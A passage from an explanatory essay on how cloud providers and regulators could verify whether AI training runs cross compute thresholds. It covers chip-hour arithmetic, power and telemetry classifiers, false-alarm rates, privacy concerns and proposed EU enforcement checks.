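A provider with only the first signal has to use the hardware method and guess the utilisation. The upper limit calculated from chip hours can be too high to show whether a training run stayed below a threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, that limit is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so someone who knew only the chip hours couldn't rule out that the model had passed California's threshold, although Meta's own total is 3.8 × 10^25.

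### 60,000 chips for 90 days

To show how few customers could train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, Heim and colleagues estimate that it takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. They give no peak rate. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, these figures give

60,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (7.776 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

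which is more than half as much again as the run requires. The figures come to 10^26 only if each chip peaks at about 630 trillion FLOP/s. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a slower version of the chip or left a generous margin.

At 989 trillion FLOP/s, about 38,000 chips running for 90 days would be enough, as would 60,000 chips running for 57 days. A provider that used 60,000 chips for 90 days as its cut-off would therefore overlook some customers it should check. In 8-bit arithmetic, about 19,000 chips running for 90 days would be enough. Chip hours don't show which number format a customer used, so a cautious provider has to assume the faster one.

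### Experiments with power and other signals

To classify workloads, a cloud provider has to learn what each kind looks like from outside. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier that used records from a university computing centre to distinguish between AI workloads running ten kinds of neural network, and was right 95% of the time. Few studies have tested whether outside signals can separate training from everything else. Three from 2026 have, but none measured a training run large enough for compute thresholds to cover. The results below apply to operators who don't try to hide what they are doing.

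Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during both training and inference, and of 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before.

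Training was easiest to recognise when the software adjusted the parameters after the forward and backward passes. This adjustment moves a lot of data through memory, and the chip briefly draws less power during it. Every training recording contained at least one complete adjustment. In the DeepSeek-V3 setup that Zhao and colleagues describe, a training step took almost 20 seconds, so a probe would need longer recordings to be sure of capturing a complete adjustment.

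In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Their data include 983 ordinary runs on nine models of chip, 446 of them training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

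Classification was less accurate on unfamiliar hardware. A classifier fitted to one kind of data-centre chip was still right more than 90% of the time on another kind, but classifiers fitted to consumer graphics cards were often right less than 50% of the time on data-centre chips. A provider would need to collect new examples when it buys a new kind of chip.

The third study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), examines the power demand of a whole data centre, measured at one meter. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which takes less power. The building's demand therefore rises and falls in a rhythm, about once a second in the study's model. Inference has no such shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

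Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a large run. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In hourly readings, the rhythm disappears and training looks like the steady industrial load described in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

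All of these recordings are synthetic, so they show that the method works if real data centres behave like the model. Measurements from real cloud data centres support at least the idea that chips in training peak together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports an earlier study in which training peaked within about 3% of the available power, while inference left about 21% unused. But the program detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it.

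### False alarms and privacy

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The problem is worse when training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag 99 of those and wrongly flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

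Compute accounting can remove most of these false alarms, because few customers use enough chips to come near a threshold. If only 50 of the 10,000 workloads are large enough, and half of them are training, the same classifier would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. Heim and colleagues also propose asking large customers to declare what they are running, and following up when the classifier's result contradicts the declaration or is uncertain. This approach works well as long as the error rates hold for large workloads, which providers would have to test on their own clusters.

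False alarms also add up over repeated checks. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues also combine a day's recordings into one test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their classifier gives a probability, so its users can choose how high that probability must be before it raises an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers.

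Customers may object to any monitoring because it could reveal what they are building to a rival or a foreign government. The usual reply is that providers already hold most of these records and don't need to see code, data or parameters. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers pass information to the government only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

That reply is weaker for detailed physical measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a network's structure and parameters from physical signals, and other research that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. One reading per second probably reveals much less than ten million per second, so a regulator should start with the slower signals and use a fast probe only where they leave real doubt.

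The chip itself could also certify a fact about a workload, such as the number of operations, without revealing anything else. Some data-centre chips have a protected area that could support this. Nobody had fully tested such certificates in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

### What the label "training" includes

Much of this work is ordinary engineering. Gargiulo and Kulp had to measure how far a chip's power drops when software adjusts a network's parameters, because nobody could have derived it from Turing's definition. Heim and colleagues expect providers to update their classifiers as hardware and training methods change. A provider that checked its customers would be using the empirical approach to computation every day.

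But which categories to look for depends on what the observer needs to know, not on the measurements. Rahman and Tajdari separate training from all other workloads because a regulator would need that distinction. They mention earlier researchers who used similar signals to find hidden cryptocurrency mining. Those researchers would have grouped an AI training run with everything else that wasn't mining.

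The physical categories also differ from the legal ones. A classifier would probably have labelled both Company A's and Company B's generation of synthetic text as inference, but under the European Commission's guidelines only Company A's operations count. That difference depends on who published what, which power measurements cannot show.

The same problem affects reinforcement learning. California's law very probably counts the computation a model uses to write its attempts, although from outside this looks like serving users. Conversely, an experiment that a developer later abandons looks like training, but the Commission leaves it out of the released model's total.

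*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference become more alike, the distinction between them may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. For synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the distinction already doesn't match the rules. A provider can supply totals for each kind of work, but the developer's records are needed to show which totals belong to a particular model.

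### Checks proposed for the EU

The study by Erben and colleagues, which the EU's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, considers two kinds of violation. A developer might report too low a total or not report a large run at all.

The study recommends requiring developers to report estimates from both counting methods, to guard against totals that are too low. The Commission could add a third estimate, based on the electricity used. This check would be fairly easy to introduce because the Commission can already demand the necessary documents.

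Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates of a training run's compute can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer broke the rules. That margin is too wide to settle cases near the threshold. A developer could report 3 × 10^24 FLOP from one method and 2 × 10^25 from another. These figures fall on opposite sides of a 10^25 threshold but differ by less than a factor of ten. Both also come from the developer, so agreement between them doesn't rule out fraud.

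Records from cloud providers would be a more independent check, but it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand them, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for records to prove their own compliance. This wouldn't help much if the developer owns the data centre or is closely tied to the company that does. For those cases, Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, possibly including direct inspections.

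To find undeclared runs, regulators could keep a database of large clusters and their owners. The size threshold for inclusion matters a great deal, because about 3,300 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The cluster-reporting threshold in Biden's executive order was 10^20 operations per second, far above the capacity of such a cluster. Even the 60,000 H100s in Heim and colleagues' example peak at only 5.9 × 10^19 in 16-bit arithmetic, though they exceed the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic.

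A database would show only who could have trained a large model. To narrow the list, regulators could look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Such a result should only be a reason to investigate, because an efficient developer's model would stand out too. DeepSeek-V3, for example, might well have been flagged this way, even though its chip hours are consistent with its low compute total.

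Erben and colleagues also recommend protected whistleblowing channels for employees of AI developers and cloud providers. An employee may know things that no outside signal shows, such as which model a batch of synthetic text was for, or whether the company left a run out of its declared total. The regulator would still need to check the claim, but if the employee gave a date and a cluster, the regulator could ask the provider for specific records instead of monitoring every customer.
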